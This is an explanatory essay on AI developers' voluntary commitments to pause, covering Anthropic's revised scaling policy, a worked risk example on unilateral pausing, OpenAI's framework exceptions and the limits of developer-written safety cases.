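If a step cannot be made reversible, the remaining precaution is not to take it. Several AI companies have promised to stop under stated conditions. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety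 plans and risk reports.

Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. Whether it would depends on two quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a pause would cut this to 4%. A rival whose system carries a 15% risk might overtake it during the pause with probability $q$. Pausing then gives a risk of

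$$4\% \times (1-q) + 15\% \times q$$

which is below 10% as long as $q$ is less than about 0.55. If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the leader's own, pausing lowers the risk whatever the chance that the rival overtakes. The argument against pausing alone therefore needs a rival that is both close behind and considerably more reckless, and each company has an obvious interest in believing this of the others.

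Critics of the change say that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company that made it. A company that can drop the promise as competition grows preserves its own options while reducing everyone else's. The condition about a significant lead is also least likely to hold in a close race, when companies have the strongest motive to cut corners. The reply is that a promise its maker was never going to keep protected nobody, and an honest policy at least lets governments know that they can't rely on voluntary restraint.

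OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. AiNews reported in 2025 that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches Critical, the highest level of danger, but only until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and decides when it has met it, as it did when it ended its pauses in 2026.

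In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already have to write them. If a regulator or a company's board requires a safety case, work waits until somebody shows that the system is safe, whereas under a threshold work continues until somebody shows that it is dangerous. Supporters also like that developers can fit the argument to the system they have built instead of to a test chosen years earlier.

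A safety case, a written argument that a system is safe to use, is less reliable when the developer writes it for its own product. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. He concluded that its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. AI developers have no such record, but launch deadlines can also push them to assume their product is safe. Most of the reviewers qualified to judge their arguments work for them or depend on them for access.
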